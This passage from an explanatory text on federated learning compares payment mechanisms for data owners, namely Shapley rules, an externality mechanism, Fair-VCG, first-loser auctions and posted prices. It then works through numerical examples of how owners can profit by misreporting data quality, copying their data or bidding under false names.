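Giving owners their Shapley share also affects the whole federation. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) compares a Shapley rule with an externality mechanism, which builds on a 1979 design by Leonid Hurwicz and makes owners take account of how their data affect everyone else.

Their setting differs from a server that buys data and sells a model. The owners themselves use the model, and payments pass only between them and sum to zero. Owner i's benefit from the model is

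1 − (1 + Σ wᵢⱼsⱼ)^(−β)

where sⱼ is the number of samples that owner j contributes and wᵢⱼ is how relevant j's data are to i. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the benefit grows. Every owner has a fixed cost per sample.

The Shapley rule uses payments to raise or lower each owner's benefit to the owner's Shapley share of the total benefit. Each owner then chooses how much data to contribute.

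In the externality mechanism, each owner sends a message proposing a contribution for every member and a price for every member's data, and the rules ensure that no owner can influence the prices it faces. In equilibrium, the price an owner pays per sample of another member's data equals the value to it of one more such sample. For its own data, it receives its cost per sample minus the benefit that one more of its samples brings to itself. If a sample costs an owner 3 and brings it a benefit of 1, the others together pay 2 for it. Prices therefore differ between owners here too, depending on each owner's costs and needs.

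Alkarmi and colleagues measure welfare as the owners' total benefit minus their total cost. They prove that the Shapley rule never maximises welfare in an equilibrium where every owner contributes some but not all of its data. In such an equilibrium, at least one owner contributes more than it would in any optimum. The externality mechanism maximises welfare in every equilibrium.

A Shapley share includes an owner's value to small groups, where data are still scarce, so it can rise by more than a unit of data adds to revenue. In the three-owner federation, B's last unit adds 1.00 to revenue but 1.27 to B's Shapley share. Suppose B's cost is 1.20 per unit, so the server should buy only 7.25 units from it. If B reports this cost honestly and receives its Shapley share of revenue, it earns 14.68. If it reports 0.98, it sells all 32 units and earns 23.20, but the federation's surplus falls from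 101.80 to 99.10. Under VCG, the same lie would reduce B's earnings by 2.70, the same amount the federation loses.

Alkarmi and colleagues ask whether each owner does better in the federation than by training a model alone, which is a stricter test than covering its costs. The externality mechanism and the Shapley rule both pass when all owners have equally relevant data and the same costs. When relevance differs but nobody's data harm anyone, the Shapley rule can fail, while the externality mechanism still passes if each owner would contribute some but not all of its data both in the federation and when training alone.

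For example, suppose Xenia's model is worth 10 to her with only her own data, 10 with only Yann's data, and 14 with both, while her data are useless to Yann. She adds 10 if she joins first and 4 if she joins second, so her Shapley share is 7, less than the 10 she would keep by training alone. Under the externality mechanism, she would pay only the value of the last sample for each of Yann's samples. Earlier samples are worth more to her, so she would keep part of the gain.

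In a numerical test with three owners, the Shapley rule left some owners worse off than training alone, even when all data were useful to everyone, while the externality mechanism left nobody worse off. Alkarmi and colleagues note that the server could cover such a loss with an upfront payment, but it would need outside money.

Reciprocity is the ratio of what an owner gets from the federation, its benefit plus its payment, to its Shapley share. The federation's score is the lowest ratio among its members. The Shapley rule always scores 1 because it gives each owner exactly its Shapley share. The externality mechanism also scores 1 when the owners are identical and contribute equally, because the payments between them cancel out.

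It scores lower when the data are unequally relevant. In one test, the three owners received 0.995, 1.390 and 0.801 times their Shapley shares. The owner with the lowest ratio supplied the data most useful to the owner with the highest, and those data were worth three times as much to that owner's model as the owner's own data. In another test, where one owner's data slightly harmed another's model, the ratios ranged from 0.678 to 3.375.

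Alkarmi and colleagues also trained real models on images of handwritten digits. Three owners held 400 images each, spread evenly over the ten digits. At a cost of 0.001 per image, all three took part under both mechanisms, with similar results. At 0.01 per image, some owners would have left under the Shapley rule. When all three still contributed, the Shapley rule produced a slightly more accurate model because owners supplied more data than was worthwhile, but the externality mechanism produced higher welfare.

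**Harmful data.** An owner's records can make another owner's model worse, for example if two hospitals label the same condition differently. If an owner's data do the others more harm than good, the externality mechanism charges that owner enough that it would rather train alone. Alkarmi and colleagues prove this under some further conditions and regard it as the right outcome.

The Shapley rule also depends on how the others' data affects an owner. In tests with four owners, the rule kept in the federation an owner whose data mildly harmed the others when their data harmed that owner too. When the others' data benefited an owner, the rule kept that owner only if its own data clearly benefited them.

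Alkarmi and colleagues recommend the Shapley rule where reciprocity matters most and owners are alike, and the externality mechanism where welfare matters most. The externality mechanism's guarantee is weaker than VCG's truthfulness because its optimum is an equilibrium, so an owner's best message depends on the messages the others send. The mechanism also needs at least three members to benefit from each owner's data. In their experiments, Alkarmi and colleagues calculated the optimum directly instead of letting owners reach it by exchanging messages, and they leave a practical procedure for that exchange to future work.

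## Three ways to give owners the same unit price

In general, no payment rule can keep owners honest, always buy the best data, and pay every owner exactly the same price per unit of quality. Designers who want a single price therefore have to relax one of these aims, and they have done so in three ways. They have added a correction to the VCG payment to bring the prices closer together, paid every winner the price asked by the cheapest loser, or announced a price before anyone reports.

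### Correcting the VCG payment

Fair-VCG adds two terms, which Cong and colleagues call h and g, to each owner's VCG payment. An owner cannot change its own h, because h depends only on what the other owners report. Its g depends only on the quality it reports and never falls as that quality rises, so nobody gains by hiding data. The functions h and g are the same for every owner.

In the three-owner federation, adding a fixed bonus to the VCG payments would equalize the unit prices. VCG pays A 18 for 17 units, and B and C 36 each for 32 units. Another 2.40 for each owner raises these payments to 20.40 and 38.40, which is exactly 1.20 per unit for everyone. The server still keeps 64.80, and honest reporting is still best because the bonus does not depend on any report. But if B held only 25 units, the same bonus would give A, B and C about 1.26, 1.25 and 1.27 per unit. To choose the right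 bonus, the server would need to know the owners' data before they report. Fair-VCG therefore looks for functions h and g that do well on average over the federations the server considers possible.

Cong and colleagues measure unfairness as the variance of q/(q + p) across owners, where q is an owner's reported quality and p is the owner's total payment. An owner paid 0.25 per unit of quality has a score of 0.8, and one paid 1 per unit has a score of 0.5. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and both scores are 0.15 from theirs, so the unfairness is 0.15² = 0.0225. It is zero when every owner has the same unit price.

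However, q includes data that the server rejects. An owner whose data is rejected without pay scores 1, which counts as unfair if other owners are paid. For a perfect result, the server would have to pay as much for data it rejects as for data it uses, a much stricter requirement than equal pay for accepted data.

The computer then searches for the h and g that minimise a loss with three parts:

- the unfairness measure, with a weight of 0.4
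- the total amount by which owners' profits fall below zero, with a weight of 0.3
- the amount by which total payments exceed revenue, also with a weight of 0.3

The designer chooses the weights. Two small neural networks represent h and g, and the network for g has only non-negative connection weights, so its output cannot fall as quality rises. In each training step, the program draws 100 random federations from the server's beliefs about the owners, calculates their VCG payments and adjusts the networks to reduce the average loss. If any payment is negative, the program raises h. The training needs no real data because it aims to find a rule that works for whatever the owners might report.

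#### When participation and budget can hold together

An entry fee can be at most the profit that the least useful possible owner would make. Let S again be the best surplus with everyone's actual data, and let Sᵢ° be the best surplus if owner i instead had the lowest quality and the highest cost that the server thinks possible. Even after the largest safe fee, owner i keeps a profit of S − Sᵢ°. Cong and colleagues prove that some h and g can satisfy both individual rationality and weak budget balance in every possible federation if and only if these profits never add up to more than the surplus:

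Σ (S − Sᵢ°) ≤ S

The bank and the retailer, whose data were useful only together and gave a surplus of 60, meet this condition if neither firm's cost can exceed 30, but not if costs can reach 60. The condition becomes easier to meet as the server's estimates about the owners become more precise, because the left side shrinks towards zero.

#### What the simulation shows

Cong and colleagues tested Fair-VCG with ten owners, drawing each owner's quality uniformly from 0 to 5 and cost type uniformly from 0 to 1.

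With square-root revenue, VCG payments stay within revenue and no honest owner loses money, even without a correction. The server can't charge entry fees, because any owner might turn out to hold almost no data. The correction can therefore only increase payments, and its only purpose is fairness.

The loss settled after about 120 training steps. Cong and colleagues then calculated payments for several example federations. One of them is the federation in which every unit costs 0.20 and the server buys everything from owners with 0.5 to 5 units each. Dividing the published payments by quality gives these unit prices for six of the ten owners:

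| Quality held | VCG part per unit | Correction (h + g) | Total payment | Total per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 1.61 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 1.94 | 0.39 |

Without the correction, the largest owner would receive about 5% more per unit than the smallest, but with it the smallest receives two and a half times as much per unit as the largest. The correction adds about 0.35 to each owner's payment, which is far more per unit for an owner with half a unit than for one with five.

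This also shows in the unfairness measure, which is 0.0041 for the final payments but would be below 0.00001 for the VCG payments alone. The bonus also increased unfairness in the other three examples with equal costs and unequal quality, for instance from 0.013 to 0.020 when the cost type was 0.4.

The flat bonus makes more sense when the server rejects some owners. In the example where ten owners hold one unit each at different costs, the server rejects four. With the VCG payments alone, unfairness would be about 0.039 because the rejected owners would receive nothing. Paying everyone a bonus reduced it to 0.015. The server buys from only about half of the owners in a typical random federation, so training produced a bonus that narrows the gap between accepted and rejected owners, even though it widens the gap between small and large ones.

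Owners with equal costs can also be on different sides of that gap. When every cost type was 0.4, the server bought only 15.6 of the 27.5 units on offer. The tied owners happened to be listed from least data to most, so the first seven sold everything, the eighth sold 41% of its data, and the last two sold nothing. The owner with 5 units received 0.36 and the owner with 3.5 units received 1.76, but their profits were the same because the owner with 3.5 units spent 1.40 on contributing.

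The bonus can also push the server over budget. When every cost type was 0.8, the server bought only 3.9 units. The model earned 6.25, and the VCG payments of 3.13 just covered the owners' costs. The ten bonuses came to 3.53, 0.40 more than the server had left. Plain VCG payments would have stayed within the budget here too. Cong and colleagues estimate that federations like this, in which every owner's cost is above some threshold, occur with probability below 1%.

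Shi and colleagues write that Fair-VCG rewards owners by "setting the same unit price for data quality for all data owners", but this is only the ideal that the unfairness measure describes. Cong and colleagues report that unfairness stayed positive throughout training. They explain that zero unfairness would mean payments proportional to quality, which cannot satisfy both individual rationality and budget balance.

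In the paper's examples, a fixed price has to be at least 0.80 per unit when every cost type is 0.8, or the owners lose money. At that price, the server would pay 22 for the 27.5 units in the federation with a cost type of 0.2, where the model earns only 16.6.

The method also becomes slow in large federations. For each of 100 random federations, a training step solves one purchasing problem with all owners and one more for each owner left out. That is 1,100 problems per step with ten owners and about 100,000 with a thousand. *Intelligent Agents for Auction-based Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, calls for more efficient ways to learn the payments as the number of owners grows, and for comparisons with other sharing rules such as the Shapley value.

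### Paying the first loser's price

A reverse auction can pay all winners the same unit price if the cheapest owner who loses sets it. RRAFL, an auction that Jingwen Zhang and co-workers introduced in 2021, works this way. Shi and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Each owner states the cost of taking part. The server divides it by the owner's reputation, a score based on the owner's past work, which serves as a check on quality.
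2. The server ranks the owners by this unit bid and selects the k lowest.
3. It pays each winner its reputation times the unit bid of owner k + 1, the first loser.

Suppose two owners win, with reputations of 0.8 and 0.5, and the first loser's unit bid is 50. The winners receive 40 and 25, so both are paid 50 per unit of reputation.

The three-owner federation can use the same rule if data quality replaces reputation. Suppose the server wants exactly two owners, and each owner must sell all of its data or none. A and C win because each has a unit cost of 0.50, while B's is 0.98. Both receive B's price of 0.98 per unit, so A is paid 16.66 and gains 8.16, and C is paid 31.36 and gains 15.36.

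#### Why fixed lots keep owners honest

For any owner, let t be the k-th lowest unit bid among the other owners. If the owner bids below t, it wins and receives t per unit, because the owner who bid t becomes the first loser. If it bids above t, it loses. Its bid therefore affects whether it sells but not the price it receives, so an honest bid is best for the same reason as in a second-price auction.

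For C, t is 0.98. C receives the same payment for any bid below 0.98 and loses the sale if it bids higher. For B, t is 0.50, so B could win only by bidding below 0.50, and would then receive 0.50 per unit for data that cost it 0.98.

In return, the server gives up some surplus, because leaving out B's data lowers the surplus from 106.14 to 101.50. With k = 3, no owner loses, so there is no price to pay the owners.

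The first loser's bid can also be too high to use as the price. If B's unit cost were 3.00, the server would owe A and C 147 for data that earn it 126. A server with a fixed budget can use the proportional-share rule that Yaron Singer proposed in 2010. The server accepts owners in increasing order of unit cost, as long as each owner's unit cost is at most the budget divided by the total quality accepted so far, including that owner's. The unit price is the lower of the first loser's unit cost and the budget divided by the accepted quality.

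With a budget of 40, the server again accepts A and C. It rejects B, whose unit cost is 0.98, because the budget would cover only 0.49 per unit if the server bought all 81 units. A and C each receive 40/49 = 0.82 per unit, which is below B's unit cost, and the server spends exactly 40. C could not get more by stating a higher cost. If C stated a unit cost above 0.82, the server could not afford both owners' data at that price and would reject C.

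#### When owners choose how much to sell

The argument changes if the server buys a set amount of data and can take part of what an owner offers. Suppose it buys 40 units, all 17 from A and 23 of C's 32. The cheapest unit it turns down now belongs to C, so the price is 0.50 and neither owner makes a profit.

C can do much better by offering only 23 units and hiding the nine it would not have sold. It sells the same amount as before, but B now has the cheapest unsold data, so the price rises from 0.50 to 0.98. C gains 23 × 0.48 = 11.04, and A gains 8.16 without changing its offer. The server pays 39.20 instead of 20 for the same 40 units.

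The server could prevent this by ignoring an owner's unsold data when it sets that owner's price. C would then receive 0.98 per unit whether or not it hid anything, because without C the server would have to buy 23 units from B. Without A, the server would buy C's nine spare units at 0.50 and eight units from B at 0.98, for a total of 12.34, so A would receive only 0.73 per unit. These are the VCG payments for a fixed purchase of 40 units. Honest reporting is again each owner's best choice, but the unit prices are no longer equal.

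Fixing the number of winners avoids the problem as long as each owner is a single bidder. If C enrolled as two owners with 16 units each and the server wanted two winners, one of C's bids could win alongside A's, and C's other, losing bid would set the price. The server must therefore check who is behind each bid.

#### Owners who arrive during training

RRAFL collects all bids before training starts. *Online Auction-Based Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning with Budget Constraint* (Zhang, Wu and Pan, 2022) adapts it to owners who arrive later. The server chooses among the early arrivals with the proportional-share rule. The server also splits all owners into two groups by identification number. Before each later round, it uses each group's bids to set a threshold price for the other group, so no owner's bid affects its own threshold.

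For example, suppose three owners in one group state unit costs of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, and three in a second group state 0.50, 0.80 and 1.00. Each has a reputation of 10, and the server bases each threshold on a budget of 15. The first group's bids give a threshold of 0.75 and the second group's give 0.80. The server uses each group's threshold as the other group's price, so it pays 0.80 to the two cheaper owners in the first group and 0.75 to the cheapest owner in the second. It turns away the owner in the second group with a unit cost of 0.80, although it would accept an owner with the same cost in the first group.

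Owners who join earlier are paid for more rounds. The server also raises an accepted owner's price if the threshold goes up and the budget allows. Random grouping should keep the two thresholds similar in a large federation, but prices are no longer exactly equal under this rule, which is the tradeoff for keeping owners honest.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, as long as enough of the budget remains, an owner does best by reporting its true cost and arrival time. They assume that owners do not collude. An owner can delay its arrival but cannot claim to have arrived earlier than it did, because the server would detect that it had not uploaded a model.

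### Posting a price in advance

The server can also announce a price per unit and let each owner decide whether to sell. Nobody then gains by lying about costs or holding back data, since neither changes the price. However, the server has to guess the right price.

The table shows how this works in the three-owner federation, where the best possible surplus is 106.14.

| Price per unit | Owners who sell | Revenue | Payments | Server keeps | Social surplus |
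|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | A and C | 126 | 36.75 | 89.25 | 101.50 |
| 1.00 | A, B and C | 162 | 81.00 | 81.00 | 106.14 |
| 1.20 | A, B and C | 162 | 97.20 | 64.80 | 106.14 |

If the price is slightly too low for A and C, all the surplus is lost. But the server has a reason to avoid the prices that maximise surplus. If it knew the costs, it would post a price just above 0.50, buy only from A and C, and keep nearly all of their surplus of 101.50. Adding B's 32 units would mean paying A and C 0.98 per unit as well, which would leave the server only 82.62.

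The price can also be too high. Suppose B's unit cost is 1.10 and the server posts 1.20. B sells all 32 units, although the server would ideally buy only 17.9 of them, and the surplus falls from 103.04 to 102.30. The server could limit the amount it buys, but then it would need a way to choose between owners who all accept the price. If it posted 1.00 and took the first two owners to respond, it might get A and B. The surplus would be 86.14 instead of 101.50, because a posted price doesn't reveal that C's data cost half as much as B's.

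#### Tailored prices

If the server knows more about the owners, it can offer each of them a different price. In *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of a single price with tailored prices. Their data owners were 40 Raspberry Pi computers that trained simple models together over Wi-Fi.

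In their model, each owner chooses a probability q of joining each round, is paid P × q, and bears a cost of c × q², where c is the owner's cost parameter. The owner may also value the finished model. To keep the finished model from leaning towards owners who join often, the server divides each owner's update by q, so an update from an owner who joins one round in five is multiplied by five.

Luo and colleagues compared three ways of spending the same budget: one price for everyone, prices proportional to the number of samples an owner holds, and prices tailored to each owner's cost, data and interest in the model. The table shows how many seconds each method took to reach a target loss, a measure of the model's error.

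| Data | One price | Price by data size | Tailored price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 903 | 791 | 711 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,969 | 1,384 | 926 |
| Handwritten letters | 2,735 | 1,758 | 1,448 |

Training was 21% to 53% faster with tailored prices than with a single price. It also reached a target accuracy sooner in all three tests. On the handwritten digits, reaching that accuracy took 411 seconds with tailored prices and 1,767 with a single price. The owners' total gain was also higher with tailored prices.

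But the single price in this experiment was per unit of participation, so an owner with a thousand samples earned the same for joining a round as an owner with ten. Prices by data size are closer to a single price per unit of data quality, and tailored prices beat them by a smaller margin, 10% to 33%. On the artificial data and the letters, most of tailored prices' advantage over the single price came from paying by data size instead of participation.

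The tailored prices also conflict with equal pay. Suppose two owners hold equally useful data and have no use for the model, but one has eight times the cost parameter of the other. If neither takes part in every round, the higher-cost owner receives four times the price and joins half as often. The server pays that owner more because it needs some updates from every owner to train an unbiased model, and the owner would otherwise hardly ever join. Owners who value the model highly receive lower prices, and some pay to join. In one test with 40 owners, the number who paid rose from 0 to 5 as the average value owners placed on the model increased.

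Luo and colleagues assume the server knows every owner's cost. If the server had to rely on reported costs, the same pricing rule would reward owners for exaggerating. Suppose an owner would join 10% of rounds if it reported its cost truthfully, and its pay is only a small part of the budget. If it overstated its cost parameter eightfold, its price would rise about fourfold. It could then join only 5% of rounds, as the server would expect from the stated cost, and still make 3.75 times its honest profit. The researchers leave private costs to future work.

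The price can also depend on speed. *Price-Discrimination Game for Distributed Resource Management in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Zhang, 2023) proposes paying each device for every second by which it beats a deadline. The server has to wait for the slowest device in each round, so it gains nothing if the others finish sooner. It therefore tries to set prices at which all selected devices finish together.

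This can make prices very unequal. If one of two otherwise identical devices holds twice as many samples, it must run its processor twice as fast to finish at the same time. Its energy use for training is then eight times as high, and so is its price per second saved. Per sample, it earns four times as much as the other device. In simulations, the method balanced the model's error, training time and payments well. Each device calculates its own lowest acceptable price and reports it to the server, but the analysis does not cover devices that overstate it.

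In the externality mechanism of Alkarmi and colleagues, prices depend on who uses the data. Owner i's price for a sample from owner j is

βwᵢⱼ/(1 + Σ wᵢₖsₖ)^(β+1)

As before, w is relevance, s is the number of samples and β sets how fast the benefit grows. If β is 0.5 and the weighted samples add up to 99, owner i pays 0.0004 for a sample with relevance 0.8 and 0.0001 for one with relevance 0.2. Both work out to 0.0005 per unit of relevance, so each owner pays a single price for data weighted by its relevance to them. Another owner who already has a larger amount of relevant data would pay less for the same samples.

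Flexible prices also did better in a more recent experiment, though the comparison is weak. *A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2025) describes a federation in which intermediaries buy data from workers for the organisation that wants the model. A learning algorithm that chose the payment strategy gave the organisation a much better result than either a fixed price of 10 per unit for all workers or random prices between 0 and 10. As the number of intermediaries grew, they collected much more data without significantly increasing the organisation's budget. However, the test included only one fixed price, at the top of the random range, and a well-chosen fixed price might have done better.

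### Comparing the three rules

The table compares the rules when owners cannot overstate their data quality. The last three rows use the three-owner federation with a bonus of 2.40, two winners and a posted price of 0.75.

| | Corrected VCG payment | First loser's price | Posted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same unit price for all sellers | Rarely exact, and the learned correction can widen the gaps | Yes | Yes |
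| Honest about costs | Yes | Yes, if each owner sells one fixed lot | Yes, since nobody reports costs |
| Reason to hide data | None | Yes, if the server buys a target amount | None |
| Best purchase | Yes | Only by chance | Only if the server guesses well |
| Payments within revenue | Yes without the correction if returns diminish, but the correction can break this | Needs a cap if the first loser's bid is high | Depends on the price and the amount bought |
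| Price per unit in the example | 1.20 for A, B and C | 0.98 for A and C | 0.75 for A and C |
| Server keeps in the example | 64.80 | 77.98 | 89.25 |
| Social surplus in the example | 106.14 | 101.50 | 101.50 |

The corrected VCG payment looks best in the example only because the bonus of 2.40 was chosen with full knowledge of the owners' data. In a federation of many small owners with similar data, the plain VCG payment gives nearly equal prices, and a correction like the one Fair-VCG learned would make them less equal. The first loser's price suits a server that picks a set number of similar devices for each task. A posted price is the easiest to explain and check, and it works best for a server that has bought similar data before and knows roughly what such data cost.

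## What happens when owners misstate their data quality

The comparison of the three pricing rules assumed that owners cannot overstate their data quality. If they can, the two numbers they report behave very differently.

When B overstated its unit cost as 1.20, the server bought less from it, and B's profit and the federation's surplus fell by the same amount. The units B still sold were as good as the server expected. A false quality report, by contrast, costs B nothing and changes what the server receives. For example, the server may pay for 32 units and plan its other purchases around them, but receive only 16.

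### An assumption that carries the proof

If B holds 16 units but claims 32, the server can "accept" 32, which no honest report would allow, so the truthfulness proof no longer applies. Cong and colleagues rule out this case by assumption in Fair-VCG.

Shi and colleagues object that "the truthfulness of self-reported information cannot be guaranteed in practice". They count trust in owners' reports among the field's simplifying assumptions, which make a scheme workable but may not hold in real use. The objection is right about quality, but costs are less of a problem. Under a VCG payment, an owner acting alone gains nothing by misstating its cost, so the server doesn't need to check it.

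*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* argues that whenever rewards depend on what owners report about their data volume, accuracy or cost, their dominant strategy is to report the best possible result and skip the expensive training. This claim is too broad for costs, but it holds for volume and accuracy if nobody checks them.

*OursFed* (Xin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this claim for another kind of quality, which is how evenly an owner's data lead the model to treat different groups of people. In its model, each owner scores its own data and reports the score. The server sorts owners into classes by reported score and cost, and the owners in a class share a reward. In equilibrium every owner reports the highest score, so the server learns nothing from the reports.

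### Claiming data that do not exist

Suppose B in the three-owner federation holds only 16 units, at its usual cost of 0.98 each. If it reports 16, the server has 65 units and the model's revenue is 145.12. B receives 19.12 and spends 15.68, for a profit of 3.44. If B claims 32 units, the server expects revenue of 162 and pays B 36. B still spends only 15.68, so its profit rises to 20.32, while the model's actual revenue is still 145.12.

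B's extra 16.88 comes from everyone else:

| | B reports 16 units | B claims 32 units |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to A | 20.41 | 18.00 |
| Payment to B | 19.12 | 36.00 |
| Payment to C | 41.72 | 36.00 |
| Server keeps | 63.87 | 55.12 |

A and C lose money because B's imaginary units make their real data seem less necessary. The social surplus stays the same here because the server buys the same real data in both cases.

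An owner can also win a contract by overstating its quality. Under the first loser's price with two winners, B loses if it reports truthfully, because its unit cost of 0.98 is higher than the 0.50 of A and C. If B holds 32 units but claims 80, its total cost of 31.36 comes to 0.39 per claimed unit, so it wins. The price is then 0.50, the unit cost of the owner it displaces. B receives this price for each of the 80 claimed units, or 40 in total, for data that cost it 31.36.

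Misstating the number of samples can also damage the model, because federated averaging weights each owner's upload by that number. With ten owners of equal size, each upload has a weight of 10%. An owner that triples its stated number of samples raises its weight to 25%, so its data has more influence on the model.

In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured how a model suffers when one owner overstates its data volume. They simulated 100 owners with different mixes of data, and the server selected ten per round. When one owner tripled its stated volume, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, fell by 2.58% with ordinary federated averaging and by 3.2% to 3.79% with three more elaborate methods. Accuracy also varied more from round to round. The experiment involved no payments, so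 it didn't measure what the owner would gain.

Data volume is a poor guide for choosing owners when some want to do harm, even if they report it truthfully. *FedMark-FM* tested selection methods in a simulated market of 100 owners, some of whom supplied large amounts of poisoned data. With the same budget, choosing by volume selected 12 dishonest owners and gave an accuracy of 9%. Choosing by leave-one-out scores selected about 11 and choosing by Shapley scores about 5, with similarly poor accuracy. A baseline that treated owners equally selected no dishonest owners and reached 52%.

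### Copying data under another name

B can also register a copy of its 32 units as a fourth owner, which raises the apparent supply to 113 units. Each further unit adds less revenue, so if B states its true cost of 0.98 under both names, the server buys only 35.3 of their 64 units. B then receives 34.70 in total, less than the 36 it would receive if it were honest.

To profit, B must understate its cost too. If both names state 0.84, the server accepts everything and expects revenue of 191.34. With only one of the names it would expect 162, so each name receives 29.34, or 58.69 in total. If B can train once and send the result twice at no extra cost, its profit rises from 4.64 to 27.33. Actual revenue is still 162, because the copy adds nothing to the model. A false cost report normally lowers an owner's profit under VCG, but here it lets B profit from data that don't exist.

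C has lower costs and can copy its data without misstating them. Using two names at 0.50 per unit, C sells all 64 units and receives 62.79 instead of 36. The server then buys only 3.3 units from B because the copies make it appear to have enough data. Its expected earnings are 165.31, but its 52.3 distinct units earn only 130.22. Because the copies displace real data from B, the surplus falls from 106.14 to 102.45 even if copying costs nothing.

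Both gains depend on the server trusting its formula. If the server instead trained models with and without the data under each name, it would pay C nothing, because each of C's two names could replace the other and so neither would add anything. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) shows that, in markets where new data add less and less value, copying isn't rewarded by leave-one-out scores or by the Banzhaf value, which averages an owner's added value over all groups with equal weight.

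Shapley values reward owners for duplicating their data, which is why North Clinic could gain by enrolling the same scans twice. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) found the same pattern in an experiment with handwritten digits. One party held images of 0 and 8, and the other held images of 2 and 8. As the second party added copies of itself, up to four, the combined Shapley value of that party and its copies rose, and the honest party's fell.

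A rule that pays nothing for duplicates can also penalize an honest owner whose data is copied. *FedMark-FM* includes copying another owner's material among the tricks to expect in a market. If a rival obtained B's records and enrolled them, measured leave-one-out payments would fall to zero for both owners.

### Merging and splitting

Owners can also raise their VCG payments by merging, without misstating their data. B and C would gain more by merging than A and B would. A joint bid for their 64 units would bring B and C 87.78 instead of 72, because A's data alone would earn only 74.22. A would still receive 18, so the server would pay the whole difference and keep 56.22 instead of 72.

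Splitting lowers the payment, though. If B divided its 32 units equally between two names, it would receive 33.76 instead of 36, as C would.

Diminishing returns provide this protection. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves a similar result: a buyer in a VCG auction can't gain from false names if the other buyers' combined valuation is submodular, meaning that an item adds less value the more items they already have. This condition fails when a rival offers 5 for a pair of items and nothing for one alone. A buyer who bids 8 for the pair then pays 5, but two false names that each bid 4 for one item pay only 1 each.

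The same weakness appears when a model needs a minimum amount of data. Suppose a model earns 100 with ten units and nothing with fewer. Elm Clinic can supply ten units at a cost of 2 each, and Fir Clinic offers ten units as a single package for 30. Under one name, Elm receives 30. Under two names with five units each, it receives 20 per name, for a total of 40. Under ten names with one unit each, it receives 12 per name, for a total of 120, which is more than the model earns.

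*VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) states that VCG is truthful and efficient if each bidder submits one bid under its own name. The paper also cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, a rule that fully resists false names can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible total value in an auction of m items. With nine items, that is a fifth. A server that can check who is behind each bid avoids this loss.

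### What a fixed unit price prevents

The table compares VCG payments with a posted price of 1.00 per unit, at which all three owners sell. In the copying example, B states a cost of 0.84 to the VCG server under each of its two names.

| What B does | VCG payment | Payment at 1.00 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Holds 16 units and reports 16 | 19.12 | 16 |
| Holds 16 units and claims 32 | 36.00 | 32 |
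| Holds 32 units and reports 32 | 36.00 | 32 |
| Adds a copy under another name | 58.69 | 64 |
| Splits 32 units between two names | 33.76 | 32 |
| Bids jointly with C (payment to both) | 87.78 | 64 |

A fixed price removes the reward for merging and the penalty for splitting, since a unit earns the same whoever sells it. It does not stop owners from inventing or copying data. Copying becomes easier because B no longer has to understate its cost, and each false unit earns the full price because the price doesn't fall as the server buys more.

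### Why payments cannot make owners reveal quality

*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) shows why payments that depend only on participants' reports generally cannot make owners report their quality honestly. VCG works when each participant's private information affects only that participant, as B's cost does. B's quality affects what the model earns for others but does not change B's own costs.

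Suppose a server may buy a set of scans from one clinic. The scans are worth 40 to the server if they are sharp and 25 if they are blurred. The clinic's cost is between 20 and 35, and only the clinic knows its cost and the quality of its scans. Ideally, the server would buy sharp scans at any of these costs, and blurred scans only when the clinic's cost is below 25.

1. The server must pay the same amount for every sale. If some statements led to a higher payment, every clinic that wanted to sell would make them.
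2. For the same reason, it must pay the same amount, perhaps zero, to every clinic it turns away.
3. To get sharp scans from a clinic with a cost of 35, a sale must pay at least 35 more than a refusal.
4. A clinic with blurred scans and a cost of 30 then gains 5 by calling its scans sharp, and the server pays for scans that are worth only 25.

Jehiel and Moldovanu prove a general version of this result. They assume that participants' information is independent and affects the decision. If someone holds information that matters to others but not to that person, no rule that always selects the best outcome can keep participants honest. This holds even for the weaker Bayesian form of truthfulness and with no limit on the budget, so a subsidy would not help.

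There is an exception when each participant's information is a single number. An efficient and truthful rule then exists under certain conditions on how that number affects the participant and everyone else. For example, if sharp scans always cost less to supply than blurred ones, a price between the two costs attracts only sharp scans. But good data often cost more, because owners have to clean records and pay experts to label them, and a price high enough to attract good data also attracts bad data.

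### Limits on what an owner can claim

Fair-VCG avoids this impossibility by assuming that owners can tell only certain lies. Green and Laffont (1986) founded the study of such restrictions in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*. They asked when the revelation principle still holds if the statements a participant can make depend on the truth. Under this principle, whatever a designer can achieve with any rule, they can also achieve with one under which honesty is best.

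*Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) describes the nested range condition. If a person of one type can pass for a second type, they must also be able to make every claim the second type could make. "No overselling" satisfies this condition. An owner with 32 units can claim 20, an owner with 20 can claim 10, and the owner with 32 can also claim 10.

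In their example, a hiring committee must submit certificates of a candidate's programming skills. The committee can hide a certificate but can't forge one. A data owner would be in the same position if the server could count or test every unit of data the owner delivered.

An imperfect check can break the condition. Suppose a server only detects claims that exceed the truth by more than 10%. An owner with 20 units can claim 22 without detection, and an owner with 22 can claim 24.2, but the owner with 20 can't claim 24.2. If payments rise with claimed quality, every owner will add 10%. The server could still learn the true amounts by dividing every claim by 1.1, although no owner would be reporting honestly.

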